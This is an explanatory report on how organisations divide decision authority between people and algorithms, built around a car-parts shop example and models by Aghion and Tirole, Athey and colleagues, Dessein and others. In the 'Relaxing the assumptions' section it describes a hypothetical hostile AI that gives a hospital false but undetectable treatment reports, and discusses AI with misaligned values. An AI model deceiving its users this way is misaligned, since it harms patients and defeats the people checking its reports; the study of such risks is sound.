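# Who has the final word: dividing decision authority between people and algorithms in organisations

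## What does it mean to have the final word over an algorithm?

Decision authority is the power to settle what an organisation does. Firms, hospitals, courts and public agencies have always divided it among people, and they now also divide it between people and algorithms. An *algorithm* here means any system that produces a recommendation or a decision from data, from a scoring formula on one sheet of paper to an AI agent that carries out tasks by itself. A *decision right* is the recognised power to make a given decision, such as which goods to stock or which patient to see first. When a person's judgement differs from an algorithm's output, the organisation needs a rule for which one prevails. In a *human-final* arrangement, the algorithm recommends and a person decides. In an *algorithm-final* arrangement, the algorithm's output prevails, even if people contribute information or opinions.

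A shop that sells spare car parts might use software that checks the sales records every month and flags parts that sell too slowly to justify their shelf space. Suppose it flags a window regulator for a fifteen-year-old van, of which the shop sold two last year. The buyer, who chooses the stock, wants to keep it because a nearby garage looks after a fleet of these vans, and when its mechanic comes in for a regulator he also buys oil, filters and brake pads. The regulator's own sales record doesn't include those purchases. The buyer may well be right, but she may also be remembering one mechanic and forgetting forty other parts that nobody ever came in for. The shop has to decide whether she or the software gets the final word before anyone knows if she is right. This example simplifies a case that researchers studied in a field experiment with car parts.

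### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | If the buyer does nothing | If the buyer objects |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm advises and the buyer decides | The part stays | The part stays |
| The algorithm acts once the buyer approves | The part stays | The part stays |
| The algorithm acts unless the buyer objects | The part goes | The part stays |
| The algorithm decides after hearing the buyer | The part goes | The part may stay or go |
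| The algorithm acts with no one consulted | The part goes | The part has already gone |

Advice and approval have the same outcomes in the table, but advice gives the buyer more options. With advice, she weighs the flag alongside other considerations and can do something the software never proposed, such as keeping one regulator instead of four. With approval, the software prepares a complete removal order, which she can release or refuse. Amazon has reportedly adopted an approval rule for its own software. Junior and mid-level engineers there need a more senior engineer to sign off changes made with AI assistance, according to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a March 2026 column in The Straits Times.

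If the buyer only has a right to object, the algorithm's decisions take effect unless she responds. When she goes on holiday for a fortnight, every flagged part leaves the shelf, whereas none would if her approval were required. She formally has the final word on every list, but in practice she has it only on the lists she reads in time.

Timing also matters because undoing a decision has a cost. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) analyses this under the name "contingent delegation". A subordinate may start a project without asking, and the superior may stop it later, at a cost. The superior will then step in only when the mistake would cost more than undoing it. Suppose the shop must pay £30 to bring a part back from the warehouse. If the regulator is worth £100 a year to the shop, the buyer reverses the removal. If it is worth £10, she lets the removal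 stand, even though she would have refused it if asked first. A late veto therefore protects the shop against large errors but not small ones, and whether that is acceptable depends on how many small ones there are.

In the fourth arrangement the buyer reports what she knows ("fleet customer, several visits a year, buys other things") and the software recalculates, but she has no veto. Her information matters only to the extent that the calculation can account for a garage's wider custom. If her comment goes into a text box that isn't connected to the model, the shop effectively has the fifth arrangement, in which the software decides without her input. There, she learns of the decision when she sees the gap on the shelf. She can complain to the manager, who might change the software, but by then they are discussing the system rather than the decision about the regulator.

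Attempts to divide work between people and machines began well before modern AI. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) listed six respects in which people surpassed the machines of the day, including improvisation, inductive reasoning and judgement, and five in which machines surpassed people, including speed, routine work and computation. Critics have long objected that a fixed comparison overlooks how automation changes the human's job, though *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends the list as a fair first approximation. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out a scale of ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer acting without regard to the person. At some levels in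 between, the computer needs the person's approval or gives them a limited time to object. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) then gave separate levels to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so that a system can be highly automated at one stage and barely automated at another.

### The vocabulary of disagreement

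The buyer's knowledge of the garage is *private information*, meaning facts relevant to the decision that the person knows and the algorithm does not. Such information is the most obvious reason to give a person the final word. Fitts and his co-authors had already proposed, for dividing work among pilots and ground controllers, that the best-informed person should decide, other things being equal. *Discretion* is the freedom to depart from a rule or a recommendation. It comes in degrees. For example, the shop might let the buyer refuse ten recommendations a month, or require a written reason for each refusal.

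An *override* can be either a person's decision to depart from an algorithm's recommendation or an algorithm's reversal of a person's decision, so it is necessary to say who is overriding whom. The second kind is also an old idea. Fitts and colleagues wanted equipment that would prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space, because they thought machines should generally monitor people rather than the other way round.

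*Adherence* is the share of an algorithm's recommendations that people carry out. If the software flags forty parts for removal and the buyer removes thirty-four of them, adherence is 85 per cent. *Algorithm aversion* is reluctance to use an algorithm even when it is known to perform better. A buyer shows it if she keeps ignoring the software after seeing a year of figures in which its choices beat her own. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. A common example is a driver who follows satellite navigation into a river.

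The adherence figure alone doesn't show whether a buyer distrusts the algorithm too much or relies on it too much. A buyer who rejects half the list may be averse to software or may know a lot about local garages. If a buyer accepts the whole list, the algorithm may be very good, or the buyer may have stopped reading the recommendations.

### Formal and real authority

Most of this subject depends on Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. *Formal authority* is the right to decide under the organisation's rules, while *real authority* is effective control over what is decided. One person can hold the first and another the second because information is unevenly spread. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but she has little reason to do so when he knows far more than she does and wants roughly what she wants. Shareholders, for example, have formal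 authority over a board of directors but often control very little of what it does.

Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who looks for projects and proposes one. The agent learns what the possible projects are worth with probability *e*. The principal makes her own inquiries and learns the same thing with probability *E*. If she is informed, she picks the project that is best for her, with a profit of *B*, whatever the agent has proposed. If she is uninformed and the agent is informed, she approves his proposal. She does so because a project chosen blindly might bring a heavy loss, while his favourite brings her α*B* on average, where α is a number above 0 and up to 1 that measures how well his preferences match hers. Before the cost of her inquiries, her expected profit is

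*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α*B*

The first term covers cases where she uses her formal authority. The second covers cases where the agent has real authority, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

In the shop, the buyer is the principal and the software is the agent. Suppose the software always has a proposal (*e* = 1), the buyer looks into one flag in ten (*E* = 0.1), and α is 0.8. The software then controls nine removals in ten, although the buyer approves every one. The shop earns 0.1*B* + 0.72*B*, or 82 per cent of what it would earn with a fully informed buyer, before counting the hours she saves. If she stops looking altogether, *E* falls to zero and the software controls every removal. She then has no real authority, although the shop's rules are unchanged and still give her formal authority.

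In Aghion and Tirole's model, approving a proposal is the sensible choice for a superior who has not examined it. Even a diligent superior may not examine it, because she has too many subordinates to give each much time, or because the decision is urgent and every day spent checking is a day's profit lost. Both pressures grow when software can produce proposals faster than people can read them.

An uninformed principal can still recover some control if some projects would do real harm and the agent can prove which ones are safe. She can refuse to sign until he has ruled out the harmful ones. For example, a buyer who knows nothing about window regulators can insist that every removal order come with evidence that the part is not needed for a safety recall. This takes much less work than judging each part on its merits.

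A perfect approval record also does not mean that the approver has lost control. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from deliberate restraint, in which a superior could overrule minor decisions but saves her interventions for important ones. They suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates as one measure of real authority, but warn that subordinates may not bother to propose what they expect to be rejected. Software can produce the same pattern. If the shop retrains its model on the buyer's past refusals, the model will stop flagging the parts she used to defend, and she will rarely override it because her judgement now shapes the list.

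A better test is what the approver can do. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, argue that approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or pass it up the hierarchy. Otherwise, approval risks becoming a formality. Their subject is scientific research, but the same conditions apply in the shop. A buyer who sees only a part number and a green button can do none of these things.

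The 1997 theory assumes that the agent is a person with his own interests, who works harder when he expects his proposals to survive. This assumption does not fit software, which has no career to advance and does not work less when people overrule it. If its choices diverge from the shop's interests, the cause is the objective somebody gave it or the data it learned from. The distinction between formal and real authority still applies, because it depends on who has the information, but the results about effort apply only where there is a person whose effort can change. An algorithm also does not need to understand its position to have authority. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) observe in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that authority can attach to a machine's outputs through delegation and organisational rules alone.

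### Authority over cases and authority over the system

The discussion so far has covered single decisions, such as a buyer's decision about one regulator in one month. Other people's earlier choices determined whether that regulator would come up for a decision at all, and a buyer can have the final word on every part without having had any say in those earlier choices.

The most important choice is the software's objective. Somebody decided that the software should maximise, say, sales per metre of shelf over twelve months. If they had chosen profit per customer visit, which would also count the oil and brake pads sold in the same visit, the software might never have flagged the regulator. Whoever sets the objective influences thousands of cases at once but may not appear in the record of any of them.

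The buyer's final word also depends on what the software shows her. If the shop stocks 6,000 parts and the software flags forty, she decides only on those forty. She never sees the dead stock that the software missed, and if the screen offers only "keep" and "remove", she may not think of moving a part to a central warehouse. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, concludes from Aghion and Tirole that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers retain formal sign-off.

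Permissions determine what the software can do without a person's approval. The shop might let it send removal orders to the warehouse for parts worth under £50 but bar it from any action on brake components. The same kind of list determines which actions need approval when AI agents can make payments or delete files. Finally, the off switch is the right to suspend the whole system. A manager who has this right but no authority over individual cases must halt every removal to stop the removal of one regulator.

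Different people can hold each of these powers. Zheng and colleagues treat authority as specific to an action, so one participant may propose, another approve and a third stop the work. They count changing the authorisation rules as another action that somebody must have the right to take. An older account of supervision, from the human-factors society HFES, separates planning and programming the automation from monitoring it and intervening. Only the last two resemble what the buyer does with her monthly list. The algorithm can therefore have the final word in every case while people keep firm control of the system, as when a shop owner lets the software remove parts without asking but reviews its objective each quarter. Conversely, a person may sign every decision but be unable to change how the decisions reach her, which is probably a less comfortable position.

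Shariff (2026) argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that when a firm uses AI agents, the main source of leverage inside it shifts to whoever controls the agents' objectives and permissions. Shariff also proposes a score for the gap between the authority an organisation documents and the authority people exercise in practice, but has not yet tried it on a real organisation.

Some of the control may lie outside the organisation. Park describes three levels of control for commercial language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The vendor trains the model towards certain values, the organisation that buys access writes the instructions and designs the workflow, and the individual user asks the questions. The organisation and its users can shift the model's recommendations only within the range that the vendor's training allows. Park calls this "stacked delegation",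 in which a firm delegates judgement to a system whose limits another firm has set. A shop that runs its own sales formula does not have this problem, because its owner can change the formula. If the shop instead rents a language model to manage its stock, it can give the buyer a veto over every removal and still be unable to change how the model weighs a loyal garage customer against a metre of free shelf space.

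## When does it pay to give an algorithm the final word?

If a buyer knows that the software will have the final say whenever it has an answer, the buyer has less reason to ring the garage and ask what its mechanic needs. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model this effect in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They show why an organisation might leave a person in charge even when the algorithm would choose better, and when that reason no longer holds. They adapt Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority by having the superior rely on an algorithm instead of making her own inquiries.

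### Projects, effort and the order of moves

In the shop, the owner is now the principal, the buyer is the employee, and the software works for the owner. Each decision, such as how to use a metre of shelf, has several possible projects, and at first nobody can tell them apart.

| Project | Worth to the organisation | Worth to the employee |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's favourite | *B* | β*b* |
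| The employee's favourite | α*B* | *b* |
| A bad project | a heavy loss | a heavy loss |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 |

As in Aghion and Tirole's model, α measures how well the employee's favourite project serves the organisation, and β measures how well the organisation's favourite suits the employee. Both are above 0 and at most 1. The buyer might most want to keep parts for a mechanic she has known for years. If α is 0.9, that serves the shop almost as well as the best use of the shelf. The bad projects do so much harm that doing nothing is better than choosing at random.

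The organisation first announces who will have the final word. The employee then chooses her effort *e*, which is also her probability of finding out what the projects are worth. Effort reduces her payoff by *g*(*e*), and each extra unit reduces it by more than the last. The algorithm identifies their value with probability *E*, which everyone knows, at no extra cost. The side without the final word then reports its findings in a form the other side can verify, and the side with the final word chooses.

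In a human-final arrangement, an informed employee picks her own favourite. If she has learned nothing, she accepts the algorithm's recommendation, provided there is one. The expected payoffs are

organisation: *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*

employee: *eb* + (1 − *e*)*E*β*b* − *g*(*e*)

In an algorithm-final arrangement, the organisation's favourite wins whenever the algorithm has found it, and the employee's findings count only when the algorithm has failed:

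organisation: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

employee: *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*)

The employee raises her effort until the last unit costs her as much as it brings. When she has the final word, success brings her *b* in place of the *E*β*b* she would have received on average from the algorithm's choice. When the algorithm has it, success brings her *b*, but only in the share 1 − *E* of cases where the algorithm comes up empty. The two first-order conditions are therefore

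human-final: *g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*β)*b*

algorithm-final: *g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*)*b*

Because β is at most 1, the right-hand side of the human-final condition is at least as large as that of the algorithm-final condition, so she works at least as hard when she decides. Athey and colleagues compare the drop in effort when the algorithm decides to a driver falling asleep at the wheel. A better algorithm reduces effort in both arrangements, because *E* has a minus sign in both conditions.

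The organisation has a reason to prefer human-final only if having the final word makes the employee put in more effort. Who decides matters only when both sides are informed, which happens with probability *eE*. In those cases the algorithm's choice is worth *B* and the employee's is worth α*B*, so if effort did not change, algorithm-final would be worth *eE*(1 − α)*B* more on average.

That effort has no value once the algorithm is good enough. The organisation's human-final payoff can also be written as *EB* + *e*(α − *E*)*B*. If *E* is at least α, the second term is zero or negative, so human-final brings at most *EB*, while algorithm-final brings at least that much. An algorithm that finds the best project 85 times in 100 should therefore have the final word over an employee whose favourites are worth 80 per cent of the best, even if she always puts in the effort.

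### A worked example

Let *B* and *b* both equal 1, let β be 0.5, and let effort cost *e*²/2. The marginal cost of effort is then *e*, so the employee chooses an effort of 1 − 0.5*E* when she decides and 1 − *E* when the algorithm does.

| α | *E* | Effort, human-final | Effort, algorithm-final | Organisation's payoff, human-final | Organisation's payoff, algorithm-final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
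| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.724 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.909 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

With a well-aligned employee and a mediocre algorithm (α = 0.9, *E* = 0.4), the organisation should let the employee decide. If she kept her effort at 0.80 under algorithm-final, the organisation would receive 0.832, compared with 0.80 under human-final. But her effort falls to 0.60, which reduces the 0.832 by 0.108, to 0.724. For this employee, the algorithm should get the final word only once *E* rises above 0.875. With a less aligned employee (α = 0.5), the same algorithm should decide, even though it fails more often than it succeeds. This employee works just as hard as the first, but half the value of what she finds goes to her own preferences.

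Having the final word motivates an employee only if she stands to lose from the algorithm's choice. If she is as happy with the organisation's favourite as with her own (β = 1), her effort is the same in both arrangements, and algorithm-final is better at every *E* below 1 unless α is also 1. An organisation that gives her the final word to increase her effort is therefore relying on some disagreement between them, but not too much.

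Without an algorithm, the employee in this example chooses full effort, and at α = 0.9 the organisation gets 0.9. Introducing an algorithm with *E* = 0.4 lowers that to 0.80 at best. To get back to 0.9, the organisation needs an algorithm with *E* of at least 0.9 if the employee has the final word, or about 0.889 if the algorithm does.

This result rests partly on the cost function. A cost of *e*²/2 is low enough that an employee working alone always finds out everything. Athey and colleagues rule this out in their general model by assuming that the cost of the last bit of effort grows without limit, although their numerical illustration uses the same quadratic function. If the cost of effort doubles to *e*², an employee without an algorithm chooses 0.5, and the organisation gets only 0.45. Adding the algorithm with *E* = 0.4 then raises the payoff to 0.60 under human-final and 0.562 under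 algorithm-final. So a mediocre algorithm can do harm but doesn't always. Athey and colleagues show that a better algorithm always helps if α is low enough or if the employee's effort responds weakly enough to the algorithm.

The strength of that response also affects who should decide. Athey and colleagues consider effort costs of *e*^(1+γ)/(1+γ), where a higher γ makes effort less responsive. The table above uses γ = 1. At γ = 5, with α = 0.9 and *E* = 0.4, the employee's effort is 0.96 when she decides and 0.90 when she does not. Because this difference is so small, the algorithm should have the final word, by 0.888 to 0.878. The paper's closed-form condition for this cost function does not follow from its own first-order conditions. Those conditions make the ratio of human-final to algorithm-final effort ((1 − *E*β)/(1 − *E*))^(1/γ), whereas the printed ratio is inverted and has γ as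 its exponent. The printed condition implies that the algorithm should always decide when γ = 1, which the first row of the table contradicts. All the figures here come from the first-order conditions.

### Four types of AI

Athey and colleagues sort algorithms by who should have the final word and by whether the organisation gains from making the algorithm better.

| | Algorithm-final | Human-final |
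|---|---|---|
| A better algorithm pays | Replacement AI | Augmentation AI |
| A worse algorithm pays | Unreliable AI | Antagonistic AI |

Replacement AI is so accurate that the employee's effort hardly matters, and the organisation trains it intending to do without her. It needs a lot of good data, possibly from purpose-built experiments, because existing records may not cover the cases that matter. Augmentation AI supports a well-aligned employee whose effort does not fall much as the software improves. Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school that quotes Athey, gives the example of software that ranks loan or job applications but does not decide on them. In the worked example with α = 0.9, when the employee has the final word, improving the AI benefits the organisation from *E* = 0.45 upwards. Below that, the loss from reduced effort outweighs the gain from better recommendations.

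When the algorithm decides but often finds nothing, the organisation still needs the employee's effort as a reserve. It might then want unreliable AI, because an employee who knows that the software fails regularly keeps looking. The worked example gives this idea only limited support, since a worse algorithm helps the organisation under algorithm-final only if α exceeds 0.5, and in every such case having no algorithm would be better still. With other cost functions, intermediate reliability can be best, but few firms probably know their employees' effort costs well enough to find the right level.

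With antagonistic AI, the employee has the final word, but the algorithm sometimes recommends a project that is bad for her and only slightly worse for the organisation. She works harder because she dislikes what will happen if she has nothing better to propose. If α = 0.9 and *E* = 0.4, as before, but half of the algorithm's recommendations are now for a project worth 0.8 to the organisation and nothing to her, her effort rises from 0.80 to 0.90. The organisation's payoff rises from 0.80 to 0.846, which is still less than the 0.9 it would get with no algorithm. In the version with doubled effort costs, where the algorithm is worth having, the same bias raises the payoff only from 0.600 to 0.603.

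Miller describes a hiring case in which the antagonism comes from removing a bias. An algorithm trained on the past choices of managers who favour people like themselves will copy that preference and keep the managers content. If the firm retrains it on a broader set of candidates, the managers may start to read every application so that they can argue for the person they wanted anyway. They then work harder, but to preserve the bias the firm was trying to remove. If the firm lets the algorithm overrule them, they have little motivation to read the applications. The model also assumes that the employee never quits, which is probably its weakest assumption, since the software is designed to annoy the employee.

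### When the better-informed side is biased

In the model, whoever lacks the final word can prove what they have found, but a buyer often can't. A mechanic may have told her, for example, that the garage is about to take on ten more vans, and she has no proof of it. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) considers a superior who can either ask for a report and decide herself or hand over the decision. Dessein finds that she should hand it over as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her own uncertainty.

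Suppose the right amount of shelf space for van parts in a shop is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 metres. The buyer knows the right figure but always wants one metre more, and the shop's loss is the square of the error. If she decides, the loss is always 1. If the owner decides without asking her, he picks 5 metres and loses 8.3 on average. Asking her helps only partly, because he knows she has a reason to exaggerate. She can credibly tell him no more than "a little" or "a lot", and she will say "a lot" whenever the right figure is above 3 metres. He responds with 1.5 or 6.5 metres and loses 3.1 on average. The shop therefore loses least if she decides. If she always wanted three extra metres, the loss from letting her decide would be 9, and the owner should decide by himself.

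If an algorithm makes the final decision using an employee's unproven reports, she has a strong incentive to inflate them. If the designers then discount her reports, the algorithm can't use much of what she knows. Giving her the final word may waste less of that knowledge.

Dessein's case for delegation depends on the biased, better-informed side adjusting its reports strategically, as people do, so it applies less well when that side is an algorithm. Software that always recommends one metre too many does not exaggerate further to make up for an owner who discounts its advice. Once the owner knows about the extra metre, he can subtract it and has no need to hand over the decision.

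Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the superior worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict is extreme. But Marino (2007) shows in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* that a veto is better than delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it stops the agent from going ahead with poor projects. For yes-or-no decisions, which include many decisions about algorithmic recommendations, it may not matter whether the superior listens to an adviser or delegates. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) find in *Accept or Reject* that both give the same result when an uninformed superior relies on a slightly biased adviser.

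### Authority can move without a change in the rules

An algorithm can shift decision authority between people without deciding anything itself. In *Strategic Automation and Decision-making Authority*, Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim (2019) study a firm with an established product and a new one, such as petrol and electric cars. An executive must decide how far to favour the new product. The new product's manager knows the market better than she does, but cares less about the established product than she would like. The executive can decide without the manager's information, or delegate the decision and accept the manager's bias.

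The executive can also automate some of the routine tasks. In the model, an automated task produces the same output whatever the investment decision, so automating a division's tasks makes that decision matter less there. If the executive makes the decision, she automates the electric division, because she knows least about it. Automating half the tasks there cuts the value of the manager's information by two-thirds. If the manager makes the decision, she automates the petrol division to protect it from his bias.

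Let *w* be the weight the manager puts on the established product's profit, where 1 would mean that he cares about it as much as the executive does. (Dogan and colleagues call this α, but it differs from the α above.) The executive should make the decision herself if the automated share of a division's tasks is at least 3 − 1/*w*. For *w* = 0.4, she should delegate only if less than half of the tasks are automated. If *w* is 0.5 or more, she should delegate at any level of automation that the model allows. The manager may lose authority because the firm has automated work several levels below him, even though no software does his job. When Dogan and colleagues let the manager advise the executive, more automation also makes his advice less informative.

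Workload can also shift authority. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that an overloaded superior leaves real authority with whoever makes the proposals. A firm that gives its staff the final word and then triples their caseload therefore loses most of the gain it hoped for. In the worked example, suppose the software flags 200 parts and the buyer has time to look into 40 of them. With α = 0.9 and *E* = 0.4, the shop gets 0.80 on each of those 40 if she has the final word and 0.724 if the software has it. On the other 160 it gets 0.4 either way, because she knows nothing about them and the software's proposal goes through. Averaged over all 200, the advantage of giving her the final word falls from 0.076 to 0.015.

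*AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) reaches a related result about company strategy. In its model, AI does well where data are plentiful but lacks credibility where a choice calls for judgement. The AI therefore needs less formal authority where its analysis is strongest, because people are inclined to follow it there anyway. Giving it the final word would have the most effect on choices that call for judgement, where people trust it least.

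### Relaxing the assumptions

The 2020 model assumes that when the algorithm finds an answer, it pursues the organisation's aims, apart from any bias the organisation deliberately builds in. It also assumes that each side can verify the other's reports and that everyone knows *E*. Models from 2025 and 2026 drop these assumptions, mostly one at a time.

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider an AI that may be working against its user. A hospital knows that a risky treatment helps 40 per cent of patients. It gains 1 for each patient it treats correctly and loses 1 for each it treats wrongly, so without further information it treats nobody and gets 0. It then gives the AI an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and asks what share of each group needs treatment. If the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI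 reports this truthfully, the hospital gets 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI could instead report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. The hospital cannot detect the lie, because the report matches the known average of 40 per cent, so it treats everyone in the larger group and gets −0.6 per patient.

The remedy in this model is to limit what the AI knows. If only a quarter of patients need treatment and the AI sees only an attribute that singles out 1 per cent of them, it can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1 per cent. Its possible benefit shrinks correspondingly. Fudenberg and Liang relate this to the choice in Athey and colleagues' model, because leaving the decision to a person amounts to giving the AI no attributes, so authority becomes a matter of degree. The worst case is very pessimistic for something like a stock-control formula,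 which can have a badly chosen objective but has no reason to hide it.

Aghion and Tirole's model and Dessein's both assume that the principal knows the agent's bias. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues consider this unrealistic for AI in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025). In their model, the principal is unsure about the AI's values, its accuracy and the options open to it. They prove that she should hand over every possible decision only if the AI's values are almost identical to hers. The values can differ much more if she hands over only a particular kind of decision.

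One of their examples concerns bets on rain. The AI puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent on days when it will certainly rain and at 40 per cent on days when it certainly won't. A person who always says 50 per cent should let this AI take or refuse bets for her, since it never does worse than she would and sometimes does better. The AI is good enough for this task even though it still makes mistakes. When it puts rain at 60 per cent, for instance, it will turn down a bet that risks 90p to win 10p if it rains, which she would gladly take if she knew that 60 per cent meant certain rain. By the same reasoning, the shop could let its software remove cheap parts without consulting anyone and still keep it away from prices. This reasoning is harder to apply when an AI has more options, because it also gets into situations that a person would never have faced, and some of those may be worse.

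The assumption that people can check an algorithm's work is harder to defend. In the 2020 model, an employee who has found nothing can safely accept the algorithm's report because she can check it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human capacity to check is becoming the scarce resource. The cost of producing work with AI falls with the price of computing, while the cost of checking it depends on people's time and experience. They describe a growing class of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, where firms have a private incentive to go ahead unchecked. They also warn against using AI to check AI, since both may have the same blind spots. Their theory is about the whole economy and they do not test it, but for a single firm it implies that a buyer who can't check a recommendation for less than it is worth has to approve or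 refuse it blindly.

The assumption that everyone knows *E* is the easiest to test with numbers. Suppose the algorithm's true *E* is 0.4, but the employee believes it is 0.9. With α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and effort costs of *e*²/2, her effort under human-final drops from 0.80 to 0.55 and the organisation gets 0.675 instead of 0.80. Under algorithm-final, her effort drops from 0.60 to 0.10 and the organisation gets 0.454 instead of 0.724. Overconfidence in the algorithm therefore does more than twice as much damage when the algorithm decides. If she instead believes the algorithm is useless, she puts in maximum effort, and under human-final the organisation gets the full 0.9.

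Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, find a similar asymmetry in a different model. Their worker divides limited capacity between doing each project well and taking on more projects. If she judges the AI correctly, a more capable AI always raises total output. If she overrates it, she takes on too many projects and gives each too little capacity, and over some range of capability, a better AI lowers output. If she underrates it, output still grows with capability, but more slowly. The firm may profit from her scepticism, because it pays for the AI on every project and she takes on fewer of them. Correcting workers' beliefs is therefore most useful when they overrate the AI.

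People may not correct such beliefs on their own. In a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan, which Qi and Wang review, people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes continuously adjusting an AI's authority as evidence about it accumulates. This should help if the organisation can observe how decisions turn out, but the shop would never see the sales it lost on a part it no longer stocked.

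Athey and colleagues also leave pay out of their model. Authority motivates their employee because she cares which project goes ahead. Someone who checks invoices or labels images for a living may not care, in which case *b* is close to zero. Having the final word then gives them no reason to make an effort, so the organisation has to pay them to make one, which becomes more expensive as the algorithm improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains this problem, which Bastani and Cachon call the human–AI contracting paradox.

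Suppose checking an answer takes effort that a worker values at £1, and always catches any error. If the software is right 90 per cent of the time, checking raises the chance of a correct answer by ten percentage points, so it is worth her effort only if the bonus for each correct answer is at least £10. At 99 per cent accuracy the bonus must be at least £100, and she collects it almost every time, mostly for answers that were right before she checked. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any human effort grows without limit as the AI's accuracy approaches 100 per cent.

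A worker may accept the software's answer even when her own judgement is better. If she is right 90 per cent of the time, the software is right 85 per cent of the time, and a correct answer earns her £10, thinking for herself earns her an extra 50p on average. She won't do it if avoiding the effort is worth £1 to her. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) makes this point formally and proposes a bonus for decisions that people reach independently. In this example, a bonus of more than 50p would be enough.

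## Do people who can overrule an algorithm improve its decisions?

In Athey and colleagues' model, an employee with the final word either knows what the projects are worth or knows that she doesn't, but real employees can also be confident and wrong. The buyer might overrule the software to keep a part for a garage, unaware that the garage has just lost its van contract, and the shop would do worse as a result. Letting her overrule the software makes the shop money only if her good overrides gain more than her bad ones lose.

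### The condition for overrides to help

Let *c* be the share of her overrides that are correct, *G* the average gain from a correct one and *L* the average loss from a wrong one. Overrides help if

*c* × *G* > (1 − *c*) × *L*

which is the same as *c* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

Suppose she refuses 20 of the 40 removals on this month's list. Keeping a part that should stay earns the shop £50 a year, and keeping one that should go costs it £20 in wasted shelf space. The shop therefore benefits only if she is right about more than 20/70, or about 29 per cent, of the parts she keeps. If she is right about six of the 20, the shop gains £300 and loses £280, leaving it £20 better off. If she is right about five, it gains £250 and loses £300, leaving it £50 worse off.

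A person who overrules an algorithm can be wrong most of the time and still improve its decisions if a correct override helps much more than a wrong one harms. If right and wrong overrides matter equally, more than half of them have to be right. This is difficult because a good algorithm is right in most cases, so most of the possible overrides would be mistakes.

| Software's errors in 100 decisions | Overrides | Errors the overrides correct | Correct decisions afterwards |
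|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20, at random | 3 | 71 |
| 15 | 20 | 11 | 87 |
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 96 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 85 |

A buyer who corrects all five of the better software's errors still makes the decisions worse overall if she also reverses 15 correct recommendations. As software improves, a person can improve its decisions only by overruling it less often.

A person doesn't have to be more accurate than the software overall to improve its decisions. Someone who would get 60 decisions in 100 right on her own can improve on software that gets 85 right, if she overrules it only where she has relevant knowledge. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, distinguish "corrective" from "detrimental" overriding. Their definitions imply that, if the person keeps the algorithm's decision whenever she agrees with it, the final decisions are more accurate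 than the algorithm's exactly when corrective overrides outnumber detrimental ones.

A "broken leg" case, an old term from the psychologist Paul Meehl, is one in which a person rightly spots an algorithm's error. A formula may be very good at predicting whether a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg on Thursday should ignore it. Such cases are fairly uncommon, and the practical difficulty is that people may think they have found one when they haven't.

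### Shops

The shop with the window regulator is a simplified version of the American car-parts retailer studied in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020). The retailer had built a tool that used local car registrations, the weather and each part's sales history to forecast demand in each store and flag weak sellers for removal. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of the tool's choices. The company wanted to know whether they did so out of pride or because they had information that the tool lacked.

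In a 12-month experiment covering more than 30,000 products, a retailer followed its buyers' overrides of an algorithm in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. Stores that followed the overrides were 5.77 per cent less profitable than stores that ignored them. The overrides raised profit by more than 23 per cent for products new to the market, but lowered it for mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range.

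George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* explains why the buyers knew more than the tool about new parts. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts from a dealership, which orders them from manufacturers such as Bosch. The independent retailer sells almost none of these parts yet, so its tool has no sales history to learn from. But the manufacturers already know which parts are failing and how often, and buyers told the researchers in interviews that they talk to manufacturers all the time. Once the retailer has stocked a part for some years, the sales history contains most of what a supplier could tell a buyer, and the tool makes better use of it than the buyer does.

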